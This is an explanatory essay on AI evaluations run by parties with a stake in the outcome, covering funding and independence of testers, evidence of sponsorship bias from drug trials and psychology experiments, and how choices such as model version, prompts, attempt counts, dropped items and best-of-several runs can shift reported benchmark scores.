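# Evaluations of AI systems run by parties with a stake in the result

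## Who tests AI systems and what they stand to gain

An evaluation of an AI system tests what the system can do, how reliably it does it, or what harm it could cause. Buyers, investors and regulators use the results to make decisions, and the tester often stands to gain or lose from the outcome. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) describe claims based on benchmarks (fixed sets of scored test tasks) as a growing influence on regulation, investment and the use of models in critical systems. Few of the people who rely on these results can measure a model's abilities themselves. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore liken AI capability to a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge directly. They add that capital flows toward high scorers, which makes a high score even more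 valuable.

### The parts of an evaluation

To test how well a chatbot answers tax questions, somebody has to settle six things. The *system version* is the exact model under test, which matters because a company may change a product several times a year under one name. The *tasks* are the questions. *Elicitation* covers the prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts used to draw out the model's performance. A chatbot with a calculator and five tries will usually outscore the same chatbot with no calculator and one try. The *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, decides which answers count as correct. The *comparison* is the result that the score is judged against. A score of 70% looks good beside an older chatbot's 50% but poor beside a tax adviser's 95%. The sixth is the *report*, usually called a *system card* when a developer publishes it alongside a new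 model.

EvalEval, a project that gathers published scores into one database, finds that 78% of them lack at least one detail of the setup. The details most often missing are the limit on answer length and the decoding settings, which control how much chance affects the model's choice of words. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for fuller reporting, recommends that reports identify the auditor and describe the scope, the method and the resources the auditor had access to.

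### First-party, third-party, independent

A *first-party evaluation* is a test of an AI system by the company that built or sells it. A *third-party evaluation* is a test by an organisation that neither built the system nor is under its developer's control. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* notes that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice, partly because one organisation can write a test and another can run it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests models, lists OpenAI in *Our funding* as a client for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Google DeepMind as a client for model evaluations.

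The term "third-party" does not rule out such payments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as those meant to confirm or add evidence to claims about safety. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for the word "independent". It requires that evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and publish what they find without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, funds and model access. Even a named contributor to an evaluation may lack that freedom. In a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

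A *stake* is anything an evaluator gains or loses depending on the result, such as money, market position, a lawsuit, a cause or future access. A *conflict of interest* is a situation where a stake could sway a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a practical way to spot one from the policy of METR, a non-profit that tests leading models for dangerous abilities. METR staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have materially less trust in the assessment. By that standard, a conflict can exist even if everyone involved has behaved well.

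### Who runs the tests that developers cite

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, developers ran 68% themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, and the same few recur across developers. Developers fund some of the organisations that help evaluate them. The rest of the money comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The field is also small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators, along with an American and a British government body.

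The mapping could include only what evaluators and funders disclose. For example, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from gifts by OpenAI employees and 32% from gifts by Anthropic employees, all without conditions on their use, and that none came from the companies themselves. Without that disclosure, a count of corporate grants would miss these gifts. System cards are also selective, because the developer decides which tests to cite. They also leave out tests that outsiders ran after the release.

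Those later tests are numerous. In EvalEval's database of 134,652 published scores, 92% are third-party and 8% are first-party, almost the reverse of the proportions in the system cards. Both findings can be right because one study counts evaluations in launch documents and the other counts individual scores wherever they appear. However, the essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* observes that the figures the outside testers Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis produce after a release are not the ones people cite most.

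### What each party gains

The table shows how each party's incentives would push results if nothing counteracted them. Researchers have also measured how much results actually vary with the tester's interests.

| Party | What it can gain | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sales, investment, lighter regulation, pride in the work | Higher scores for ability, lower scores for danger; occasionally an alarming result that advertises the model's power |
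| Rival | Customers and prestige at the other company's expense | Lower scores for the competing system, or tasks on which the rival's own product is strong |
| Publisher | Licence fees, a better position in a copyright case, readers who come to its own site | More errors and more copying in AI answers that draw on its material |
| Campaign group | Attention, donations, a new law | More of the harm it campaigns against, or less if it campaigns for AI |
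| Commercial tester | Repeat business, sales of related services | Kindness to clients; severity where the tester also sells the cure |
| Government body | Help for national industry, support for a policy, a larger budget | Kindness to domestic companies and severity to foreign ones; more danger if the budget depends on danger |
| Philanthropic funder | Progress for its cause, value in its donors' investments | More danger if the cause is AI safety; good news if the donors own shares in AI companies |

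The evidence is most direct for developers' incentives. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* describes how competitive pressure to show constant progress leads companies to tune their models to rank highly. Several other parties have conflicting incentives. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies evaluated each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Each had a reason to find fault with a competitor's model, but also a reason to restrain its criticism because the competitor was testing its own.

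A single test can also involve parties from several rows of the table. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

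Some of the strongest stakes involve no payment. Outside safety testers depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), and an evaluator who embarrasses a company may not be given access again. Adan and colleagues describe this as an implicit pressure to avoid certain findings, which can operate without censorship. This pressure shaped how they classified evaluators' resources. They treated a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but a developer's free credits as only partly so, because the developer can withdraw them.

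Evaluators' career prospects can also give them a stake in the result. According to METR's own disclosures, cited by Bak-Coleman, one person on its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered "No" to a checklist question about whether evaluation staff *simultaneously* work for the developer, but the question was too narrow to cover this conflict. Formal rules tend to be clearest about money. For instance, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) excludes ownership by the developer and payment that depends on the findings.

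Evaluators' convictions can also give them a stake in the result. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does most good and has put a lot of money into AI risk. Critics can agree that an evaluator has an ideological stake and still disagree about the direction of the bias. Ties to effective altruism might lead evaluators to exaggerate danger, but *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a campaigner against human extinction from AI, argues that evaluation organisations consistently avoid mentioning extinction at all.

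### Stake, bias, error and fraud

Arguments about tests run by interested parties often conflate four different charges. A *stake* is part of an evaluator's circumstances, and a contract or list of shareholders can establish it without any examination of the test. *Bias* is a consistent tendency in the method or reporting that would push the result in the same direction if the tester repeated the test. *Error* is a difference between the result and the truth. *Fraud* is intentionally inventing results, altering them, or misdescribing how they were produced.

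A little arithmetic separates bias from error. Any score is the sum of three things:

score = true rate + bias + chance

Suppose a chatbot would answer 60% of all tax questions correctly in ordinary use, and a tester draws 100 of them at random. Chance will typically move the score by about five percentage points either way (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100). Suppose the tester has also spent weeks polishing the prompts for this one chatbot, which adds five points that ordinary users would never see. A score of 65% could then come from the polished test with average luck or from a neutral test with slightly good luck, and a reader can't tell which from the score alone. If the questions happened to be hard, the polished test could even produce a score of exactly 60%. With 10,000 questions, the typical error from chance shrinks to about half a point, but the five points of bias remain.

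Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. It is bias if the tester drops a bad run in the sincere belief that something went wrong with it, and fraud if the tester knows the run was sound and hides it to mislead readers. The published report may look identical in both cases, which is one reason to be cautious about alleging fraud.

In a hypothetical test, a company compares the coding assistant it sells with a competitor's. It collects 2,000 faulty programs that neither company has seen before, gives both assistants the same tools and time, uses an automatic check to decide whether each repaired program works, and publishes every output. Its own assistant repairs 62% of the programs, and the competitor's repairs 55%. The company has a large stake in the result, but the test is sound, because chance would rarely produce a gap that size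 and anyone can run the check again. The stake may still have influenced the choice to test program repair and the decision to publish, since a company that had lost might have kept quiet. The result is therefore good evidence of how well each assistant repairs these programs, but weaker evidence of which is better overall.

Now take a university group with no money from any AI company and no view about the industry. It wants to know whether AI can prepare a tax return. To save money it uses a free chatbot that is a year out of date, allows one attempt, supplies no calculator, and reports that AI cannot do taxes. Every one of those choices lowers the score. The finding is biased, and probably wrong about current products, although nobody had an interest in it and nobody lied. (A purist might add that academics gain from striking papers. Complete disinterest is rare.)

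### When the tester's identity is evidence

Rejecting a result only because of who produced it is a version of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. A claim that a coding assistant repaired 1,240 of 2,000 programs is true if that many programs now work, whoever reports it. Rejecting results from every party with a stake can also lead to a contradiction. If a developer reports that its model passes a safety test and a rival reports that it fails, both have a stake, and a reader who rejected both reports as false for that reason would have to conclude that the model neither passes nor fails.

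A tester's stake in the result matters when readers cannot check the work themselves. The weight they should give a favourable report then depends on how likely the tester would be to issue one if the model were unsafe. Suppose a reader initially thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the tester passes 90% of safe models but also, by mistake, 20% of unsafe ones. After a favourable report, the reader should put the chance that the model is safe at 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the tester instead leans toward the developer and passes 98% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, the same report raises that chance from 50% to only 62%.

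An unfavourable report, by contrast, is stronger evidence when it comes from the leaning tester. It lowers the chance of safety to 5%, compared with 11% from the even-handed tester, because someone so reluctant to give bad news must have had strong grounds. A *finding against interest*, a result that hurts the party reporting it, therefore carries special weight. METR (2026), which relies on Anthropic for access, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in May. It concluded that the document did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised the sample size and framing of a survey the document used. This is evidence that METR does not simply defer to Anthropic, but it is only a partial example of a finding against interest because a watchdog also gains from a reputation for severity.

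According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the removals and to list, in general terms, what was missing. It also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers cannot choose among those interpretations without seeing the evidence, so they have to rely on METR's judgement, which makes the job talks and METR's need for future access relevant.

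## How far a stake shifts results

Medicine has the longest record of comparing tests by who paid for them. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) drew on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the company's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach overall conclusions that favoured it. These ratios compare how often studies were favourable, not how large a benefit they found. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did.

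Careless research does not explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference in how well the two groups of studies randomised patients, followed them up or reported all their outcomes. The sponsored studies were better at blinding, which in a drug trial means hiding who receives which treatment. Checking only for these standard faults would therefore have missed the bias. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed less often with their own results.

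The pattern has exceptions, though some are weaker than they look. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 infant-formula trials, found no significant link between funder and conclusion. But 32 of the 40 industry trials had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 with declared funding from other sources. The ratio of these rates, about 1.26, is close to Cochrane's, but eleven trials are too few to distinguish it from chance. Animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol, provides a better counterexample. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger estimated benefits in studies without industry funding. However, 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 without industry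 funding.

### How every sponsor's drug can win

Heres and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined 30 company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. They replaced the drugs' names in the abstracts with "Drug A" and "Drug B", hid the doses, and asked two physicians, who did not know who had paid for the trials, which drug came out ahead. In 27 of the 30, the physicians picked the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions when different companies paid for them.

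Trials of the same drugs can reach different results without anyone falsifying data, because their designs differ. Dose is the simplest example. Evidence from the mid-1990s put the best range for risperidone at 4 to 8 mg a day, with more side effects and no extra benefit above it. Risperidone's manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials, while competitors consistently used higher doses, in some cases up to 12 mg. Several trials set the dose of olanzapine too low, capping it at 15 mg when 20 mg was more effective.

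Timing and the choice of patients can have similar effects. Doctors must raise the dose of risperidone in steps but can start olanzapine at full strength, so a short trial favours olanzapine. Risperidone had also been on sale for more than five years when some newer drugs were tested against it. Unless a trial excluded patients who had already failed to improve on risperidone, it could enrol people whom the drug was unlikely to help.

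A sponsor can also choose a comparator or an outcome that makes a win likely. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials used a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug as the control. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial focused on weight gain, where the sponsor already knows its drug causes little and the rival's causes a lot. The result would be true, but doctors would learn almost nothing new from it. Some reports also described favourable results in detail and put unfavourable ones in a brief sentence at the end.

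Heres and colleagues considered most of these problems subtle, did not attribute them to an intention to mislead, and acknowledged that they could not prove any of them had changed a result. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, came closer to isolating the sponsor's effect by comparing trials of exactly the same drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Eli Lilly's Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

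Randomisation and double-blinding did not remove the effect, since all the trials in Oostrom's data used both. Differences in dose, trial length and patients did not explain it either. Most of the effect arose because trials were more likely to be published when the manufacturer's drug did well, and it shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. The published record can therefore mislead even if every published trial is accurate. These findings suggest that the design choices Heres and colleagues listed were not the main cause, although Oostrom notes that some choices may be missing from the data.

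### Bias in honest people

A stake can also change what people sincerely believe. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a series of experiments based on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be plaintiff or defendant, gave both sides the same case file, and asked them to predict how much a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs' predictions were almost twice as high as defendants'. Because the roles were random, the difference could not have come from people picking the side they already believed in. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated one of the experiments in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019) and got largely similar results.

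Babcock and colleagues then looked for a way to reduce the bias. Their 98 business students could earn money or course credit for an accurate prediction, yet the two sides' predictions differed by an average of $21,783 on a claim of $100,000. The gap fell to $4,676 when participants first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Telling people about the bias had not worked in an earlier experiment, where participants expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune. A company comparing its own model with a rival's could adapt the listing method by having its testers write down, before they see any scores, how the set-up might favour the company's model.

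Professional training does not remove this bias. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five difficult cases that the rules did not settle. Auditors who imagined that the company under audit had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The gap appeared even though the exercise was hypothetical, the auditors had nothing to gain, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

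In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues had members of the public advise either the buyer or the seller of a company. The advisers then privately estimated the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimate by only $0.13 million, but they were $4.2 million below the experts. Advisers paid a fixed fee also favored their clients, and the method of payment made no significant difference, though with only 56 advisers the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The results do show that taking a side can be enough to bias a valuation, which matters for evaluators who have no financial interest but work closely with a developer.

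Payment is still relevant. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully after researchers changed how the auditors were assigned, paid and checked.

### When disclosure backfires

A common remedy for a conflict of interest is to declare it and let readers adjust for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw it for about ten seconds from a few feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

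| Adviser's situation | Average suggestion (true average: $18.16) |
|---|---|
| Paid for the estimator's accuracy | $16.48 |
| Paid for high guesses, estimator not told | $20.16 |
| Paid for high guesses, estimator told | $24.16 |

Disclosure therefore made the advice worse. The suggestions rose by $4, but the warned estimators discounted them by only about $2.50 more, at most, than the unwarned ones did, and the warned estimators' guesses were less accurate. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once the other person has had fair warning, or may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted.

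Later experiments found more benefit in disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation and their audience learned how good the advice had been. Church and Kuang found the same when investors could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when a professional norm put clients first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, whereas a doctor with a conflict of interest usually believes their own advice. Cain, an author of the original study, has a reputation at stake in this argument. But Church and Kuang had already acknowledged that investors in their experiment could punish bad advisers with a certainty that is rare in real life.

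The two sets of results are compatible. Disclosure seems to help when somebody can catch bad advice afterwards, and can do harm otherwise. A funding statement in an AI evaluation is therefore more useful if outsiders can rerun the test. The statement alone gives readers little idea how much to subtract from the score.

### The evidence on AI

There is little direct evidence on AI. The survey of 519 evaluations in system cards established who ran the tests, but that cannot show whether developers' scores are biased in their own favour. Measuring that bias would require a comparison like Oostrom's for drugs, with the same products and the same measure under different sponsors. AI products change quickly and test set-ups often go unreported, so two scores for one model may come from quite different tests. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing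 Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, add that the leading developers largely control what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what becomes public. This control makes it harder to get independent results for comparison.

Outsiders have checked individual medical AI products. Hospital researchers found, for instance, that one vendor's model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did worse on their patients than the vendor had reported. The vendor's stake might explain part of the gap, but so might differences in patients and records between hospitals.

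Cochrane's ratios are therefore not estimates for AI. The effect of a stake could be larger in AI, since drug trials have standard outcome measures and public registries, while an AI company can choose among many benchmarks and adjust the prompts for each. It could be smaller for tests that anyone can download and rerun cheaply. AI evaluation also has a source of bias with no obvious counterpart in drug trials, because a company may use its own model to grade a comparison, and AI graders tend to score their own output higher.

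### Two trials of coding assistants

Two well-known randomized trials of AI coding assistants found opposite effects on speed, though the testers' stakes may not explain the difference. In 2023 GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that sells the assistant Copilot, reported that programmers who used Copilot finished a task much faster than those who did not. In 2025 METR, which sells no such product, reported that experienced developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI.

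The trials measured different kinds of work. GitHub's participants were freelance programmers who each wrote the same small web server from scratch. This was a self-contained, common type of task, so the assistant's training data probably included many similar programs. METR recruited developers to fix problems and add features in large open-source projects they had worked on for years. They already knew the code well, and they had to check that anything the AI wrote met the project's standards. The trials also used different tools. An assistant could plausibly speed up the first kind of work and slow down the second, so both results could be accurate.

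The size of the sponsorship effect in medicine also makes it doubtful that GitHub's stake explains the whole gap. If sponsorship had inflated GitHub's speed-up by 49%, as in the drug trials Oostrom studied, removing the inflation would leave a speed-up about two-thirds as large, not a slowdown. The comparison is loose, because nobody has measured the equivalent figure for software. GitHub's stake may have mattered more in the choice of task. A company that sells an assistant has good reason to test it on work the assistant does well, much as a drug company has reason to choose a favourable dose. The result is sound evidence about short programming tasks started from scratch, but GitHub's customers mostly maintain existing code.

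METR had its own interests because it studies the danger that AI will speed up AI research. Finding a slowdown made that danger look less immediate, although a surprising result also attracts attention. The developers in its trial had no product to sell, but they believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. That error would have biased a survey of users in the vendor's favour even if the vendor had no part in it.

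METR's 2026 follow-up is the best evidence that something other than the tester's stake can change these results. With newer tools, its estimates leaned toward a speed-up. METR considered the data unreliable because some developers would no longer take part if they had to work without AI, and others held back tasks they did not want to do without it. This probably removed some of the work where AI helped most, so the true speed-up may have been larger than the estimate. METR's interest in the result had hardly changed between the two studies, but the tools had improved and developers had become less willing to work without them. To find out how much of the original gap came from GitHub's stake, researchers would have to give the same developers both kinds of task with the same assistant and see how much of the gap remained.

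## Tracing the choices behind a score

Every evaluator makes choices like GitHub's choice of task for its Copilot trial, and a reader can check them one at a time. For each choice, the reader can ask which option would favor the evaluator, then look for evidence of how the evaluator decided. Choices that worked against the evaluator's interest need little further attention. The evaluator may also have had a good reason for a choice that served its interest, but if the reader can't find one, that is grounds for trusting the score less.

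### The list of choices

| Choice | Push from a developer's stake | Push from a critic's stake | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System version | The strongest build, even if customers cannot get it | An old or restricted build | Exact model name, date and safeguards |
| Tier and effort | Paid tier, longest thinking time | Free default | Scores at several levels |
| Prompt and tools | Prompts polished for the product | A generic prompt and no tools | Prompts tuned on separate questions |
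| Attempts per question | Many attempts, with the best or commonest answer counting | One attempt, or success every time | Number of attempts and the rule for combining them |
| Items dropped | Questions the model fails | Questions the model passes | A list of dropped items, with reasons older than the scores |
| Grader | Lenient, or the company's own model | Strict | Agreement with human graders |
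| Comparison system | A weak or poorly configured rival | A strong alternative, such as a human expert | Both systems run by one tester with equal care |
| Results published | Successes | Failures | A list of every test run |

Even when the name of a system is clear, its version can be hard to pin down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it doing some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, so it could fail a test that Mythos passes. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers of the earlier Fable 5 could not readily tell whether the top model or a lesser one was answering. Differences between versions can also favour the developer. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* notes that the public model it tested was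 only a variation of the one that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Effort settings, which control how long a model reasons before it answers, can change the size of a lead. On a hard coding test, Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5–6% at every setting. A tester would therefore find a lead of about 6 points at low effort and about 25 at maximum. But Fable 5 did best on another test, Vending-Bench, at "high" rather than "max" effort, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model.

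Prompts affect scores partly because of how graders read the answers. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) put the same cybersecurity questions to ten models with three styles of prompt. The median gap between a model's best and worst style was 7 points, and the largest was 40. The grading program read only the final line, so a model could identify the right answer and still get no credit. The order of answer choices can also affect scores. *Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that some testing software always lists the correct answer first in multiple-choice questions. Moving it changed most scores by more than 5 points.

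For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the tester also chooses a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and passes results back to it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, although the low estimate was very uncertain. A developer that tests every model in its own scaffold may therefore be measuring how well each model fits that scaffold.

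Tuning a prompt is legitimate if the aim is to measure a model's best performance. *Best Practice*, a guide from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends tuning on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. If a developer tunes its prompts on the same questions it uses for the reported score, that score can overstate how well the model would do on new questions. The guide also advises evaluators to record the settings they tried and rejected.

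Grading leaves room for judgement when answers are not simply right or wrong. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that AI graders were 96.5% accurate on average in a task with known answers. But their leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed instructions, and changing the grading model shifted it by up to 56.1 points. Safety tests are especially sensitive to the choice of grader. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that swapping the grader changed the estimated rate of unsafe answers more than swapping the prompts did. A company grading with its own model is less worrying when the model only has to check answers against an official solution. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) used Gemini this way on chemistry olympiad problems, and independent experts confirmed the gold-medal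 result.

Missing results are the hardest to interpret. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that two Indian models have no published score on a widely used science test. Their developers may never have run the test, or may have withheld a result they disliked, and the public record doesn't show which. *GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication by developers as common. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on nine benchmarks that developers had optimised for and ten that they had not, and found no statistically significant sign of optimisation or strategic reporting. A comparison of so few benchmarks could miss a modest effect, but the finding is evidence against assuming that every missing score conceals a poor result.

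### One model, five scores

Suppose a company has written 500 questions about building regulations. Its model has a 90% chance of answering each of 300 easy questions correctly, a 70% chance on each of 100 medium questions, and a 10% chance on each of 100 hard ones, where it usually makes the same mistake. With one attempt per question, it will average 270 + 70 + 10 = 350 correct answers, or 70%.

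The company can also let the model try each question several times and combine the attempts. If *p* is the chance of a correct answer on one attempt, the chance of getting credit for the question is:

- single attempt: *p*
- any of *k* attempts correct: 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- all of *k* attempts correct: *p*^*k*
- majority vote over *N* attempts: the sum of C(*N*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *j*) for every *j* above *N*/2

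C(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *N*. The voting formula assumes all the wrong attempts agree. If they are split among many answers, the correct answer can win with less than half the votes.

| Rule | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 5 correct | 59% | 17% | 0% | 39% |
| Single attempt | 90% | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Majority vote over 64 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
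| Any of 5 correct | 100% | 99.8% | 41% | 88% |
| Any of 64 correct | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

Voting almost always selects the model's usual answer, which helps on the medium questions but removes its few successes on the hard ones. The any-of-*k* rule gives credit for a single lucky attempt, so with enough attempts even a weak model approaches 100%.

In a real test nobody knows *p*, so evaluators estimate these scores from recorded attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard formula for any-of-*k*. If *c* of *n* attempts at a question were correct, the estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*). With 3 correct attempts out of 10 and *k* = 5, this is 1 − 21 ÷ 252, or 92%. Putting 3/10 into the simpler formula gives 83%, and the paper shows that this shortcut is biased. The matching estimate for all-of-*k*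 is C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*).

Published results differ by as much as the invented ones. Chen and colleagues' best coding model solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 44.5% when the researchers submitted only the attempt the model gave the highest average probability, and 77.5% when they counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt passed the tests. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), a DeepSeek model scored 72.4% on a mathematics competition with single attempts and 80.6% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that voting raised another model's score on the same competition by a similar amount, from 77.9% to 86.7%.

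All these scores can be accurate, but they measure different things. Any-of-*k* makes sense for a programmer whose software can test each attempt and keep one that works. A builder who asks about a regulation cannot tell which of five answers is right, so the single-attempt score is more relevant. All-of-*k* is more useful to someone who needs the same correct answer every time. Google DeepMind labels some of its results as "single attempt", which rules out voting, or "multiple attempts", which lets the system choose among candidate answers. A reader cannot compare two scores without such a label.

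Now suppose the company announces that its model scored 83%, against 74% for a rival. In a note, the company explains that it used a majority vote over 64 attempts and counted only 480 questions, having removed 20 as ambiguous. The 74% comes from the rival's own report, which used single attempts on all 500. The 20 removed questions were all hard ones that the company's model would have failed by majority vote, so removing them raised its score from 80% (400 out of 500) to 83% (400 out of 480). With single attempts on all 500 questions, the company's model scores 70%, 4 points below the rival.

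Each part of this example has real counterparts. OpenAI has reported results for a 500-task coding benchmark on only 477 of the tasks, and Anthropic once reported results on 489. According to Digital Applied, Anthropic took competitors' scores for its Fable 5 comparison from their own published cards and did not rerun the tests. Neither practice shows an intention to mislead, since some tasks may not run on a company's computers and a rival presumably knows how to get the best from its own model. But both practices make small gaps between companies' scores hard to interpret.

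### The best of five runs

The company could also raise its score without changing any rule, by running the whole test five times and publishing the best result. In the invented benchmark, the number of correct single attempts varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.9), which is about 7.5 questions or 1.5 percentage points. The best of five independent runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the company would gain about 1.8 points and report nearly 72% for a 70% model. In general, the gain is the standard deviation times the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are runs (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*). For ten runs, that expected maximum is still only about 1.54.

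A standard deviation of 1.5 points is realistic. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in twelve configurations, ten times each, on 500 tasks. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, and an agent's best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Turning off deliberate randomness in word choice did not remove the variation. In one pair of runs with identical settings, the first 93 tokens (pieces of text) were the same, but then the wording differed slightly. That led to different searches of the code, and only one of the runs fixed the bug. At the typical level of variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 9 runs per agent to reliably detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

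A company gains in the same way when it privately tests many variants of a model and publishes the one that scores highest. But *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) shows that closely related variants inflate the best score less than independent ones.

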